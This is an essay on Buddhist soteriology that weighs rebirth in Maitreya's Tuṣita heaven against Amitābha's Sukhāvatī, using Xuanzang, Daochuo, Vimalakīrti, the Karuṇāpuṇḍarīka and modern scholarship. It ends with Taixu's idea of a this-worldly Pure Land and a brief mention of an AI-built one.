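The bodhisattva Maitreya, the next Buddha of our world, is already teaching in Tuṣita, the fourth heaven of the desire realm. Gods in most other heavens have to wait for a Buddha to visit or go down to earth to find one. According to 84000's glossary, every future Buddha spends his second-to-last life in Tuṣita. Śākyamuni did so as the bodhisattva Śvetaketu, and he put Maitreya in charge when he left to be born in India. Of all the heavens, Tuṣita is therefore the closest to a test of whether a good teacher is enough to make a comfortable place suitable for practice.

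Most Maitreya scriptures in the Chinese canon are about his future life on earth. The exception is *The Sūtra on Maitreya's Birth in the Heaven of Joy* (84000, 2021), which differs from the glossary on when he was reborn in Tuṣita. In the sūtra, he is still a monk named Ajita in Śākyamuni's audience. Another monk, Upāli, is puzzled that Śākyamuni has predicted Buddhahood for a man who has neither practised absorption nor overcome his passions, and asks where Ajita will be reborn. Śākyamuni answers that Ajita will die in twelve years and be reborn in Tuṣita.

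### The two courts

The gods of Tuṣita prepare for Maitreya's arrival. They offer their crowns, which turn into palaces with parks, and one of them prays until jewels spring from between his eyebrows and form a palace forty-nine storeys high. Maitreya sits there on a lion throne and teaches day and night.

Later writers call the part of Tuṣita around Maitreya the inner court and the rest the outer court. The scripture does not mention this division, but it became important to people who hoped to go there. Someone born in the inner court appears on a lotus and meets Maitreya at once, while the gods of the outer court live much like other gods of the desire realm.

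A day in Tuṣita lasts 400 human years, and a god there can live for 576 million human years. Maitreya should come down to earth when his life there ends, but estimates of the date vary widely. According to the interpretation in 84000's notes, the scripture puts his descent fifty-six trillion human years away, almost a hundred thousand times the standard lifespan. Buddhists in East Asia usually say 5.67 billion years. The estimates differ partly because the Chinese number word *yi* has had several values, from a hundred thousand to a hundred million.

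### Who wanted to go there

Maitreya was the first bodhisattva to attract a devoted following in India, where his cult was flourishing by the first centuries CE. From the fourth century he became especially popular in Central and East Asia.

The scripture makes rebirth in Tuṣita sound easy. A person who wants to serve Maitreya should resolve to reach awakening, keep eight precepts, practise the ten virtues, and wish single-mindedly to be born there. Śākyamuni gives this advice to people who have "not yet grown weary of birth and death", so it suits those without the disgust that Vasubandhu thought necessary for starting the path. Even people who have broken their vows may be born there if they hear Maitreya's name, call on him and confess. When they die, he sends out light from between his eyebrows, and the gods welcome them with a rain of flowers.

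Chinese monks began seeking rebirth in Tuṣita early. The most famous was Daoan (312–385), whose biography Shinohara (2007) discusses in *Writing the Moment of Death in Biographies of Eminent Monks*. Daoan used to stand before an image of Maitreya with his pupils and vow to be reborn in Tuṣita. In the biography, a shabby stranger came to stay at the monastery shortly before Daoan died, and an official saw him going in and out through a gap in the window. The stranger told Daoan to bathe some holy monks. He then waved a hand at the north-western sky, and the clouds opened and dozens of people saw Tuṣita.

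Daoan's pupil Tanjie had a more personal reason. When he was dying, a disciple asked why he did not wish for the Pure Land. He replied that he had made the vow with his master in a group of eight, that some of the others were already in Tuṣita, and that he had not yet joined them.

The *Lotus Sutra* also encouraged this hope, in a passage quoted in *Parasutraic Narratives and Cultic Repertoire* (Ho 2023). Someone who merely copies the scripture will be born in the Heaven of the Thirty-Three, where 84,000 goddesses will greet him with music. Someone who keeps, recites and understands it will see a thousand Buddhas hold out their hands to him, and will go to Maitreya, where he will also have a hundred thousand myriads of millions of goddesses around him.

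Ho's counts from Chinese collections give a rough idea of how the two destinations compared:

| Collection | Sukhāvatī | Tuṣita |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of monks, early sixth century | 16 | 3 |
| Its seventh-century sequel | 19 | 6 |
| Stories about the *Lotus Sutra*, latest entry 706 | 3 | 4 |
| Stories about the *Lotus Sutra*, latest entry 716 | 18 | 13 |

Historians usually say devotion to Amitābha displaced devotion to Maitreya in the Tang dynasty (618–907). Ho thinks Maitreya's following may have stayed strong through the eighth century, at least among devotees of the *Lotus Sutra*. The numbers are small, and editors chose which stories to keep, so we cannot tell from this evidence how many ordinary people were devoted to either figure.

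### Three friends and a promise

In the best-known story about Tuṣita, which comes from India, Asaṅga went up to the heaven at night to learn treatises from Maitreya and lectured on them to a large audience by day. The pilgrim and translator Xuanzang (602?–664), who saw Asaṅga's ruined monastery near Ayodhyā, tells the story in his account of his travels, excerpted as *Tuṣita's Outer Assembly's Indulgent Attachment To Desires' Joys*.

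Asaṅga, his younger brother Vasubandhu and his pupil Siṃhabhadra (Xuanzang calls him Buddhasiṃha) all hoped to be reborn with Maitreya. They agreed that whoever died first and got there would come back and tell the others. Siṃhabhadra, a gifted monk of immaculate discipline, died first and had not returned after three years. Then Vasubandhu died, and when he had not returned after six months either, members of rival sects jeered that both men must have had a bad rebirth.

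One night, while Asaṅga was teaching meditation, the lamp dimmed and Vasubandhu came down into the courtyard as a shining god. He had appeared on a lotus in the inner court of Tuṣita, where Maitreya welcomed him by a new name, and he had walked round Maitreya once and come straight down. When Asaṅga asked about Siṃhabhadra, Vasubandhu said he had seen him in the outer court, so busy with sensual pleasures that he hardly had time to look up, let alone deliver messages. Asaṅga then asked what Maitreya was teaching, and learned that it was the same doctrine he taught himself.

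The *Ten Doubts* retells the story in its seventh answer, titled *Why Not Seek Birth In Tuṣita Heaven?* in Shen Shi'an's translation. Here Vasubandhu stays away for three years because he listens to a sermon first, and he reports that Siṃhabhadra has not seen Maitreya since dying. The *Ten Doubts* concludes that if minor bodhisattvas become attached to pleasure in Tuṣita, ordinary people have little chance of avoiding the same attachment.

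The story shows that a teacher is no help to a god who never goes to hear him, and that a vow and a strict life beforehand do not guarantee that he will go. It is weaker evidence about how many people fail, because Vasubandhu made the same vow and went straight in. When Vasubandhu saw Siṃhabhadra, his friend had been dead for at least three and a half human years, which is less than thirteen minutes in Tuṣita. The *Ten Doubts* uses this difference in time to excuse Vasubandhu's delay but does not allow for it in judging Siṃhabhadra, who might still have gone to hear the sermon after being distracted by the goddesses.

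The story is also awkward for Pure Land Buddhists, because their tradition credits the same Vasubandhu with the treatise on rebirth in Sukhāvatī that Tanluan explained. Pure Land Buddhism's *Why Seek Rebirth in Amitabha's Pure Land Instead of Maitreya's Tusita Heaven?* retells the story of his birth in Tuṣita and names him in a note as the treatise's author, but does not address the mismatch.

### Streams that please and streams that teach

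Daochuo and the author of the *Ten Doubts* compared the two destinations point by point. Their main contrasts are these:

| | Tuṣita | Sukhāvatī |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Good conduct may not be enough, and nobody comes to fetch the dying | Amitābha takes in everyone who keeps him in mind |
| Falling back | Many do, because the heaven lies in the desire realm | Nobody does, because the land lies outside the Three Realms |
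| Length of life | 4,000 heavenly years, then an inevitable descent | As long as Amitābha's |
| Companions | Goddesses, and many gods who love pleasure and lack faith | Only bodhisattvas, and no women |
| Streams, birds and trees | Their melodies gratify the senses | They teach the Dharma |

Daochuo accepts that Maitreya teaches the gods how to become safe from falling back, and that those who believe him benefit much as people do in Sukhāvatī. He objects to Maitreya's surroundings. A god who skips the sermon to walk by the river hears only pretty music, so learning in Tuṣita depends on the gods choosing to attend, and Siṃhabhadra did not.

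The Maitreya scripture contradicts the main premise of this otherwise good argument. In Śākyamuni's description, breezes stir the trees of Tuṣita, and they resound with "impermanence, suffering, emptiness, selflessness, and all the perfections". Musical instruments play by themselves while goddesses sing about the ten virtues, and all the gods who hear them resolve to reach awakening. More goddesses rise from the ponds, praising the bodhisattva's six perfections. The goddesses, whom the critics consider the main distraction, help with the teaching here.

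The *Ten Doubts* quotes this scripture accurately enough, but highly selectively, to prove that getting into Tuṣita takes deep concentration. In 84000's translation, meditation is only one item in a long list that includes sweeping stupas, burning incense and reciting Maitreya's name. The *Ten Doubts* also claims that Maitreya has no means of receiving the dying, although the scripture describes the light and flowers that welcome even people who broke their vows.

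A critic could reply that the teaching trees grow around Maitreya's palace and that the outer court has only ordinary trees. That would fit the story of Siṃhabhadra, but the contrast would then be between Sukhāvatī and the outer court, and Maitreya's devotees hoped for the inner court.

The scripture's description of trees may be borrowed from accounts of Sukhāvatī. No Sanskrit version survives, and 84000's introduction reports a growing consensus that the scripture was compiled in Central Asia in the early fifth century, as one of a group of similar texts that includes the *Contemplation Sutra*. By then the Sukhāvatī scriptures had been circulating in Chinese for a long time. Neither Daochuo nor the *Ten Doubts* could have used this argument, because both accepted the scripture as the Buddha's word.

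### Why devotees preferred Maitreya

The seventh doubt opens with the devotees' case, put as a question. Why seek birth in Sukhāvatī if someone who keeps the ten good deeds to a high standard will be born with Maitreya, follow him down to earth, and naturally reach sagehood in the three great assemblies where he will preach?

Xuanzang hoped all his life to be reborn in Tuṣita. He explained why in a remark that Shinohara traces to the *Fayuan zhulin*, a seventh-century Chinese Buddhist encyclopedia. He said that monks and lay people in India practised to reach Maitreya because Maitreya lives in the same realm of desire as we do, which makes the practice easy to complete. He added that teachers of every school approved of it. He feared that Amitābha's Pure Land was too hard for ordinary, defiled people to reach, since only advanced bodhisattvas can see it.

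His pupil Kuiji (632–682) had a theory of Buddha-fields that supports this worry. According to *Ji's View of the Pure Land in "Commentary of Vimalakīrtinirdeśasūtra"* (2026), Kuiji distinguished two kinds of field that a Buddha displays to others, one for bodhisattvas who have reached the ten advanced stages of their path and one for everyone below them. If Sukhāvatī is the higher kind, an ordinary person cannot be born there, even by calling on its Buddha at death.

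Yet in the *Contemplation Sutra*, murderers are born in Amitābha's pure land after calling his name ten times. Xuanzang followed an older explanation, based on a treatise by Asaṅga, that the Buddha meant a birth in the distant future. The ten calls are like a single coin that may grow to a thousand, though not in one day. Daochuo had already rejected this explanation, arguing that a treatise on the scriptures must agree with what they teach. The dispute was over whether Amitābha's vows can bring an ordinary person to a land he has not earned. Pure Land Buddhists believed that they could, and Xuanzang could not match that claim by listing the easy conditions for birth in Tuṣita.

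Each side therefore considered the other's paradise harder to reach. The Japanese monk Chinkai (1091–1152), whom Matsuo (2024) studies in *A Debate about the Pure Land and Tuṣita*, gave seven new arguments that Sukhāvatī was easier to reach. He also had to address the objection that many people born there spend a long time shut inside a lotus before they can meet the Buddha. This objection is serious for a person of the lowest grade, because by any of the dates above Maitreya will have come and gone before he leaves the lotus. It matters little for a good monk, who waits a night at most.

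Kuiji's pupil Yizhong evidently believed that Maitreya guided the dying to Tuṣita. At seventy-two he used to sit facing the north-west and picture Tuṣita's inner court. On his last morning a bright cloud came down, and before he died he asked why a great sage should come in person to welcome "a defiled and weak monk".

The monk Daoang (560–634) was less pleased by such an escort. As he lay dying, he saw musicians from Tuṣita arriving to collect him. He told those around him that a heaven only leads to more births and deaths, and complained that he had been praying for the Pure Land all along. The musicians withdrew, and another group came from the west. Ānanda made the same objection to Nanda, and Daochuo repeats it about Tuṣita.

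For a devotee of Maitreya, though, the timing of the fall is an advantage, because it returns him to earth, the best place to practise, while a Buddha is teaching there. Maitreya has been in Tuṣita for roughly 2,500 human years, which is about six days there, so someone who died now and joined him would be less than a week behind. If both lived out the standard lifespan and the devotee was reborn as a human being, he would return about 2,500 years after Maitreya, in an age when people live for 80,000 years, and Maitreya would still be teaching. According to the scripture, devotees will follow Maitreya down, hear his first teaching on earth, and go on to meet all the later Buddhas of this aeon.

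*Maitreya's Tuṣita Heaven as a Pure Land* describes how the followers of Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), founder of Tibet's Gelukpa school, regarded Tuṣita itself as a Buddha-field. In China, the preference for Tuṣita never quite disappeared. In Mahayana Pure Land's *Seeking Rebirth to Maitreya's Pure Land Is Much Harder* (2025), a modern Chinese teacher reports that some of his fellow practitioners want to be reborn in Tuṣita because Maitreya is the next Buddha of our world and everyone will be awakened in his three assemblies. He calls this a very good vow, though his own teacher rated it below birth in Sukhāvatī.

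### Maitreya's age on earth

These devotees expect to return to an extremely comfortable world, which the Buddha describes in Dīgha Nikāya 26 at the end of a long story about moral decline. A king fails to give to the poor, and poverty leads to theft, then to weapons and killing. Human lifespans shrink to ten years, and people hunt one another like animals. A few hide in the forest, come out after a week, and are so glad to find each other alive that they resolve to stop killing. As conduct improves, lifespans lengthen again, eventually to 80,000 years.

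In that age, women marry at five hundred. The only afflictions left are desire, hunger and old age. Villages stand so close together that a cock can fly from one to the next, and a king named Saṅkha rules the whole continent without violence. Then Maitreya appears, teaches the same Dharma as Śākyamuni, and leads thousands of monks, compared with Śākyamuni's hundreds. Saṅkha gives away his palace, becomes a monk under him, and reaches the goal of the monastic life.

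The *Sūtra on the Descent of Maitreya*, which Dharmarakṣa reportedly translated into Chinese in 303, goes much further. Rice grows without husks and soft clothes grow on trees, as the Buddha says they do in Uttarakuru. People pick up jewels from the ground and remark that men once hurt and imprisoned each other over these things, which are now worth no more than tiles and stones. In three assemblies, Maitreya turns ninety-six, ninety-four and ninety-two koṭis of listeners into arhats, a total of 2.82 billion people if a koṭi is ten million.

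The *Ten Doubts* is sceptical about these assemblies, arguing that people as numerous as the sands of the Ganges saw Śākyamuni without reaching any stage of awakening, and that the same will happen when Maitreya comes. This is a fair warning that meeting a Buddha does not guarantee awakening. But the scripture's figures for awakenings at Maitreya's assemblies, if one accepts them, are far higher than anything Śākyamuni achieved in a world of famine and short lives.

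Maitreya's people therefore live much like the people of Uttarakuru, yet they become arhats in great numbers. As with Abhirati, the obvious difference is that they have a Buddha. They also know, at least by hearsay, what life was like before, which the people of Uttarakuru apparently do not. Old age also remains. Saṅkha has everything a king could want but will still grow old and die, so he has a reason to leave his palace.

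Pali commentators thought that even on earth, life could be too comfortable for people to take the Buddha's teaching seriously. In the *Nidānakathā*, the introduction to the stories of the Buddha's past lives, the future Buddha sits in Tuṣita and considers when to be born. He rules out any age in which people live for more than 100,000 years, because birth, ageing and death are too remote for anyone to take a teaching about them seriously. He also rules out any age in which people live for less than 100 years, because their passions are too strong. Śākyamuni was born when people lived for about 100 years, at the bottom of this range, and Maitreya will be born when they live for 80,000, near the top.

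In the *Sūtra on the Descent*, however, Maitreya tells his listeners that they have reached him because of the good they did under Śākyamuni, when they honoured the Buddha, kept the precepts or gave to the monks. People in Maitreya's age can finish the path in great comfort, but by his account they started it in a much harder world.

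## The Sahā world: whether hardship trains better than a Pure Land

Speakers in several Mahāyāna scriptures go further than Maitreya and rank our harsh world above the pure ones as a place for bodhisattvas to work. This is the most serious Buddhist objection to seeking a Pure Land, because someone can accept everything devotees believe about Sukhāvatī, including its safety, and still conclude that they would do better to stay here.

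### A meal from a perfumed world

The best-known version of the objection comes from Vimalakīrti, a rich layman from the city of Vaiśālī, in the tenth chapter of the scripture named after him. In Thurman's translation, *Vimalakirti Nirdesa Sutra*, a crowd of monks and bodhisattvas is visiting him, and the disciple Śāriputra wonders when they will eat. Vimalakīrti tells him to keep his mind on the teaching. He then creates a bodhisattva by magic and sends him to fetch food from a distant Pure Land where even the houses and parks are made of perfume. The Buddha there never lectures. His bodhisattvas sit under scented trees, and as soon as they smell the scent they enter a concentration that produces all the virtues of a bodhisattva.

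Ninety million of these bodhisattvas come back with the messenger. Their Buddha tells them to leave their perfume behind, in case it intoxicates people here, and to hide their beauty, in case it makes people jealous. He also warns them not to despise our world. When they ask how Śākyamuni teaches, Vimalakīrti replies that he has to talk about hell, misdeeds and their consequences, because people here are like wild horses that obey only when the goad pierces to the marrow. The visitors remark that bodhisattvas who settle in such a place must have inconceivable compassion.

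Vimalakīrti agrees. He adds that bodhisattvas do more good for others here in one lifetime than they could do in the perfumed world in a hundred thousand aeons, because this world has ten practices that no other Buddha-field has:

| People who live here | What a bodhisattva can do for them |
|---|---|
| The poor | Win them by generosity |
| The immoral | Win them by morality |
| The hateful | Win them by tolerance |
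| The lazy | Win them by effort |
| The mentally troubled | Win them by concentration |
| The falsely wise | Win them by true wisdom |
| Those in the eight inopportune births | Show them how to rise above their situation |
| The narrow-minded | Teach them the Mahāyāna |
| Those who have no roots of virtue | Win them by means of roots of virtue |
| Living beings in general | Develop them without interruption by the four means of unification (usually giving, kind speech, helpful action and sharing in their work) |

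The first six are the bodhisattva's six perfections, and Vimalakīrti matches each with the people who lack it. A bodhisattva needs poor people in order to practice generosity, and nobody needs to be given clothes in a land where they appear at a wish. Practicing tolerance likewise requires people who are hard to tolerate.

Vimalakīrti's argument is good, but it is narrower than "hardship trains better". It is directly about how much good a bodhisattva does for others, and only by implication about how fast the bodhisattva advances. The hardship he has in mind is also mostly other people's. He does not claim that poverty makes the poor generous, or that being surrounded by hatred teaches tolerance to someone without compassion. He also doesn't object to Pure Lands. In their last question, the visitors ask how a bodhisattva who dies here can reach one "safe and sound", and he lists eight qualities,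 including bearing the miseries of others, resenting nobody, and examining one's own faults instead of blaming others for theirs.

### A day and a night against a hundred years

Critics of Pure Land practice can also quote the *Larger Sutra* itself. In Inagaki and Stewart's translation, Śākyamuni tells Maitreya that anyone who strictly keeps the precepts in this world for a day and night, with an upright mind, gains more merit than by doing good in Amitābha's land for a hundred years. At the same rate, ten days and nights of good deeds here surpass a thousand years of them in the Buddha-lands of other directions.

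His reason is that good deeds are harder here. In Amitābha's land everyone does good, and nobody commits "even a hair's breadth of evil". In the other lands people receive what they need without working, and few do wrong. Here people toil for what they want, cheat each other and wear themselves out. Vasubandhu judged the harmless Kurus by much the same standard.

If we treat the comparison as a fixed ratio, someone who kept the precepts perfectly for fifty years here would gain as much merit as he could in about 1.8 million years in Sukhāvatī. That is a small part of a kalpa, and nobody in Sukhāvatī has to die, so a person there will eventually overtake him unless he keeps the precepts perfectly here in life after life.

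Śākyamuni clearly does not expect this of most people. The comparison comes at the end of a long sermon on five evils, in which he describes people who rob, brawl, drink, and bully their parents, and who then spend many kalpas in the lower births. Shortly before the comparison he remarks that people here "commit nothing but evil". He seems to want those who are here anyway to make good use of their time. It would be odd to read the passage as advice against Sukhāvatī, which he recommends in most of the rest of the sutra. (The Sanskrit version lacks the sermon on the five evils, and many scholars suspect that it was added in China.)

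### The priest who chose the worst world

The *Karuṇāpuṇḍarīka* contains the warmest praise of Śākyamuni for working in an impure world. Roberts (2023), who translated it for 84000 as *The White Lotus of Compassion*, thinks it probably took shape in India in the fourth century, after the Sukhāvatī scriptures. He reads it as a reply to the natural suspicion that Śākyamuni was the lesser Buddha, since he had a short life in a rough land while Amitābha and Akṣobhya live for aeons in beautiful ones.

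In the remote past, a court priest named Samudrareṇu, whose son has become the Buddha Ratnagarbha, persuades the whole kingdom to seek Buddhahood. When his five young attendants protest that they have nothing to offer the Buddha, he gives them jewellery, a seat, a staff and a vase to present. One after another, people describe to Ratnagarbha the land they would like, and he predicts that they will have it. In this account the king, not the monk Dharmākara, will become Amitābha, and another member of the court will become Akṣobhya.

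Samudrareṇu then notices that all but one of them have avoided the age of corruption, asking instead for clean worlds and disciples who are easy to train. In 84000's text he tells Ratnagarbha that his heart shakes like the leaves of a tree at the thought of the people they have left out. He asks to become a Buddha in our world when human life has shrunk to 120 years. He expects to find salty, stony ground, flies, poisonous food, and people who despise their parents and long to slaughter each other.

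He makes five hundred vows. He also offers to suffer in hell in place of those who have earned it. He would do this in as many bodies as there are particles in a Buddha-field, with each body as big as Mount Sumeru. The assembly weeps. The king who will become Amitābha bows at his own priest's feet and tells him, in 84000's translation, "You do not remain in bliss."

Roberts points out that by this standard even Avalokiteśvara does not deserve the title "great being", because he has chosen to become a Buddha in a pure realm. Only eight bodhisattvas in the scripture vow to be short-lived Buddhas in a degenerate age.

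Samudrareṇu's complaint closely fits Amitābha's eighteenth vow. Samudrareṇu's list of abandoned people begins with those who have committed the gravest crimes and those who have rejected the Dharma, the same two groups the vow excludes. This may be a coincidence, since Buddhists often mention them together. The complaint is much less fair to the Amitābha of the *Contemplation Sutra*, who accepts even people who have killed their parents.

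But Samudrareṇu is choosing where to teach, and his choice does not show that his pupils are lucky to be here. We can admire a doctor who moves to a town with the plague and still think the town is a bad place to live. Samudrareṇu also does not think that hardship improves people. He predicts that this world's foul food will make those who live on it rougher and angrier.

In his later vows, he asks that after his death his relics should rise to the highest heaven of the form realm and fall as a rain of flowers that utter words such as "generosity" and "emptiness", much like the ripples in the ponds of Sukhāvatī. The flowers will then turn into gold, pearls and other treasures. Famine, disease and fighting will stop, and everyone who sees or uses the treasures will become unable to fall back from the path. So even the bodhisattva who chose the worst world hopes to make it more comfortable,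 and expects people to do better as a result.

### Ducks, chickens and a pint of hot water

In his *Collection*, Daochuo answers people who want to be reborn in this defiled world, rather than the Pure Land, so that they can teach others. He admits that some are fit to do this. Someone who has reached non-retrogression can live among wicked people without changing, as geese and ducks go into the water without getting wet. An ordinary person is like a chicken forced into the pond. His practice is not yet secure, so he gives way under pressure and sinks along with the people he meant to rescue.

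Daochuo next borrows an image he credits to the Indian philosopher Nāgārjuna. Someone pours a pint of hot water on a sheet of ice forty li (roughly twenty kilometres) across. A little of the ice melts at first, but by morning the water has frozen, and the ice there stands higher than the rest. Beginners who try to relieve suffering in this world likewise help a little at first, but so many things tempt or provoke them that their own greed and anger flare up, and they fall into the lower births themselves.

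Two further comparisons from the same Indian tradition illustrate why new bodhisattvas should stay near a Buddha until they are strong. A baby who strays from its parents may fall into a well or die for lack of milk, and it has to grow up before it can take over the family business. A young bird cannot fly high until its feathers have grown, so it should stay in the trees and move from branch to branch.

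Daochuo's comparisons make clear that he is arguing about beginners. They don't show how many beginners fail, and a critic could easily find comparisons that point the other way, such as children learning to walk by falling over. Vimalakīrti praises bodhisattvas who have come back to this world on purpose, and he calls their compassion "extremely firm". Daochuo is worried about everybody else, so he could accept all ten of Vimalakīrti's practices and still tell a beginner to postpone them.

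Samudrareṇu is a harder case for Daochuo, because he too is a beginner. When two bodhisattvas in another world ask their Buddha how long Samudrareṇu has been practising, the Buddha replies that he has only just resolved to awaken. By Daochuo's rule, Samudrareṇu ought to have asked for a Pure Land. The best reply is that Samudrareṇu, unlike Daochuo's ordinary people, has a living Buddha in front of him who predicts that he will succeed. He also expects to train for an incalculable length of time before he takes charge of the worst age.

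### The difficult path and the easy path

Daochuo's general case rests on the distinction between a difficult and an easy path. Conway (2023), in *Practice and Other Power in Daochuo's Pure Land Buddhism*, traces it to a treatise ascribed to Nāgārjuna. There, a questioner finds the usual bodhisattva training too hard and asks for a quicker way to non-retrogression. The treatise's author scolds him, saying only the timid and weak would ask for this, but then gives him one, which is to call the names of the Buddhas of the ten directions, including Amitābha. Tanluan later left out the scolding and all the Buddhas except Amitābha. In his version, the difficult path is like a journey on foot and the easy path is like a journey by boat.

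Tanluan gives five reasons why the first path is difficult. Followers of other religions confuse people with practices that look good, disciples who care only about their own liberation obstruct compassion, and shameless people spoil the merits of others. The pleasant results of good deeds, such as a birth in heaven, ruin people's practice. Finally, people on this path have only their own strength to rely on.

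Daochuo considers the last reason decisive. Almost any practice can belong to either path. One person meditates on something in this world, reaches the heavens of the form or formless realm, and falls when the good karma runs out. Another meditates in the same way on the features of Sukhāvatī, wishing to be born there, and Amitābha's vows carry him to that land, where nobody falls back.

Most scholars have thought that Daochuo recommended the easy path because he lived at a bad time. He calculated that he was in the fourth period of five hundred years after the Buddha's death, when people could still build temples and confess their faults but were no longer much good at meditation. Conway argues that this was not his main reason, and that Daochuo thought the difficult path would be flawed at any date. He relies on three passages in the second half of the *Collection*:

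- Daochuo compares the speed of the two paths. On the difficult one, a person has to keep up ten practices without a break for ten thousand kalpas before he becomes safe from falling back. On the easy one, he reaches safety at the end of the present life.
- Daochuo claims to quote a scripture in which the path is difficult "because of its very nature". Conway cannot find the phrase in that scripture, so it was evidently Daochuo's own choice, and it has nothing to do with dates.
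- Daochuo writes that people who practise the six perfections in this world receive a "false" reward, because they hope for Buddhahood and get more rebirths. Conway explains this from Tanluan's remark about pleasant results. Ordinary people do good in order to get something, then become attached to what they get or proud of having earned it, and so the practice strengthens what it was meant to remove.

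Daochuo also refers to a story from a former life of Śāriputra, when he was still aiming to become a Buddha. He had practised for sixty kalpas and was working on generosity when a beggar asked for one of his eyes. Śāriputra tried to talk him out of it, but the man insisted, so Śāriputra gave it to him. The beggar smelled the eye, spat, threw it on the ground and stamped on it. Śāriputra concluded that such people were impossible to save and that he had better look after himself. He gave up the bodhisattva path and lost sixty kalpas of progress.

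The beggar is both needy and hateful, the kind of person who makes Vimalakīrti's ten practices possible. Śāriputra did what the practice required, and the hardship ended his career as a bodhisattva. The story doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a better reply to Vimalakīrti than the example of the chickens, because Śāriputra was hardly a novice.

Conway's reading strengthens Daochuo's position. If the lateness of the age were the only trouble, people in Śākyamuni's own day would not have needed Sukhāvatī, and the case for staying in the Sahā world would still hold for them. Some Buddhists have argued that the age of decline is a matter of talent, so a gifted person can still succeed today. Huijing, a modern Pure Land teacher who wrote the preface to Daochuo's *Collection* in English, calls this empty rhetoric because so few people now succeed.

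But Conway probably goes too far in claiming that Daochuo rejected the traditional path as impossible. Daochuo promises that people born in Sukhāvatī will gain virtues equal to those of ten thousand kalpas of practice here, which would mean little if practice here produced nothing. In the first half of his book, he writes that meditation was the proper practice for people who lived soon after the Buddha. Conway takes the argument about the age as a tactic for winning over readers who already believed in the decline. That is possible, but it is a guess about Daochuo's motives. He may simply have thought that the difficult path had always been too long and risky for most people, and had since become worse.

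### Coming back

The people Daochuo has in mind eventually leave the place that protects them, as the baby and the bird do. Birth in Sukhāvatī is one stage in a longer career. In his twenty-second vow, Dharmākara leaves bodhisattvas free to put off their own Buddhahood and work in other worlds.

Tanluan described two ways of giving one's merit to others, which Shinran later made central to his teaching. In the "going" phase, a practitioner shares his merit with all beings and wishes that they may reach the Pure Land together. In the "returning" phase, at the last of Tanluan's five gates, the practitioner goes back into saṃsāra to lead others out. Practitioners therefore go to the Pure Land for other people's sake as well as their own.

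This is the best answer to Vimalakīrti, because it accepts most of his argument. A bodhisattva who has trained in Sukhāvatī can return to our world, where there are still poor and angry people, and practise generosity and tolerance among them without giving up the path as Śāriputra did.

One objection is that people who need help today can't wait for a murderer reborn in the lowest of the nine grades to emerge from his closed lotus. Daochuo would reply that such a man could do little good here and might do a lot of harm. Someone who leads a better life emerges much sooner, and Shinran thought that people of true faith return to this world at once. A devotee also doesn't have to choose between Sukhāvatī and helping the poor until he dies. He can give to beggars now, and by Śākyamuni's reckoning a day of good conduct here is worth more than one in Sukhāvatī.

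It is harder to see how people could learn to withstand provocation in a land without any. Avoiding provocation does not teach them to withstand it, so something else in Sukhāvatī has to change them. Pure Land writers would point to the insight into non-arising. Śāriputra despaired of "people like this" when a beggar stamped on the eye he had given him, but someone who no longer believes in solid, separate persons, himself included, has much less to be insulted by. He could find out whether an insight gained among friends would survive such treatment only by coming back to the Sahā world.

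### Whether a pure mind is enough

Other critics thought it unnecessary to go to a Pure Land. They relied on the first chapter of the Vimalakīrti scripture, in which Śākyamuni explains that a bodhisattva who wants to purify his Buddha-field should begin with his own mind, because the field is pure to the extent that the mind is. In Thurman's (1976) translation, Śāriputra wonders whether Śākyamuni's own mind was impure when he was a bodhisattva, since this world is so plainly bad. Śākyamuni reads his thought and asks whether the sun and moon are impure because blind people cannot see them.

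A brahmā in the audience says the world looks to him as splendid as the palaces of the highest gods of the desire realm. Śāriputra sees thorns, cliffs and pits. Śākyamuni then touches the ground with his toe, and the whole world turns to jewels, with everyone there seated on a jewelled lotus. He explains that his field is always this pure and that he makes it look faulty to bring inferior people to maturity. When he withdraws his miraculous power, the thorns and cliffs return.

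In most of the speech, Śākyamuni is talking about the land where a bodhisattva will one day be the Buddha. If the bodhisattva practises generosity, for instance, generous people will be born there when he awakens. In this sense a pure mind makes a pure land over many aeons, as Dharmākara's did, and a beginner still has every reason to want to be born in someone else's pure land. The miracle suggests a different, bolder idea, that this world is already pure and people's own minds keep them from seeing it.

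Teachers of Chan (Zen in Japanese) preferred the idea that people reach the Pure Land by purifying their own minds. In the *Platform Sūtra*, an eighth-century Chinese collection of sermons attributed to Huineng (638–713), a prefect asks whether people who recite Amitābha's name will really be born in the West. Huineng answers that deluded people recite the name and hope to be born there, while awakened people purify their own minds. He says the West is 108,000 li away, a distance that stands for the ten evils and the eight errors, so anyone who gets rid of them has already arrived. In the later standard version, he also asks where wrongdoers in the West should ask to go, if wrongdoers in the East call on Amitābha to reach the West.

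A Pure Land Buddhist can answer that nobody in Amitābha's land commits even a hair's breadth of evil. He can also agree that getting rid of the ten evils would be as good as arriving there. But he doubts whether ordinary people can do this here, and Huineng's wordplay does not address that doubt.

Daochuo, who died when Huineng was a small child, had already encountered people who claimed that the pure realm lies within the mind and that nothing exists outside it. They asked why anyone needed to travel west. Daochuo agrees that the Pure Land in its ultimate sense has no borders and is everywhere, and says that exceptional people can enter it by understanding that no birth really takes place. But people who cannot yet see past appearances, he says, have to trust in the Buddha and seek birth in the Pure Land, where they will still see ponds and trees.

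He adds that nothing is outside the mind in ultimate truth, but that the Pure Land may be outside it in conventional truth. The same could be said of Vaiśālī or the thorns at Śāriputra's feet. If places being only mind is a reason not to go to the Pure Land, it should also be a reason not to stay in this world.

The miracle also supports Daochuo's view. Even Śāriputra, an arhat famous among the disciples for his wisdom, saw thorns until the Buddha touched a toe to the ground, and he saw them again when the miracle ended.

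## Pure Lands built on earth, and one proposed for the age of AI

Huineng thought that people with pure minds did not need to be reborn in the western Pure Land, while Daochuo thought that most people should seek rebirth there. In the 1920s several Buddhists in China, Japan and Taiwan proposed turning this world into a Pure Land through ordinary work. More recently, the technology entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen has imagined a superintelligent machine doing much of that work for everyone.

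### Taixu's good society

The Chinese monk Taixu (1890–1947) made the idea famous in two essays, published in his own journal in 1926 and 1931. Zamorski (2025), in *‘This-Worldly’ Pure Lands and East Asian Modernity*, compares them with similar essays from Japan and Taiwan. Taixu called his goal the "Pure Land in the human realm". In the second essay he defines a Pure Land as "a kind of good society" and says government, industry, education, the arts and morals must work together to produce one. He asks how hard it would be to turn an impure and evil China into a Chinese pure land if people thought and acted well.

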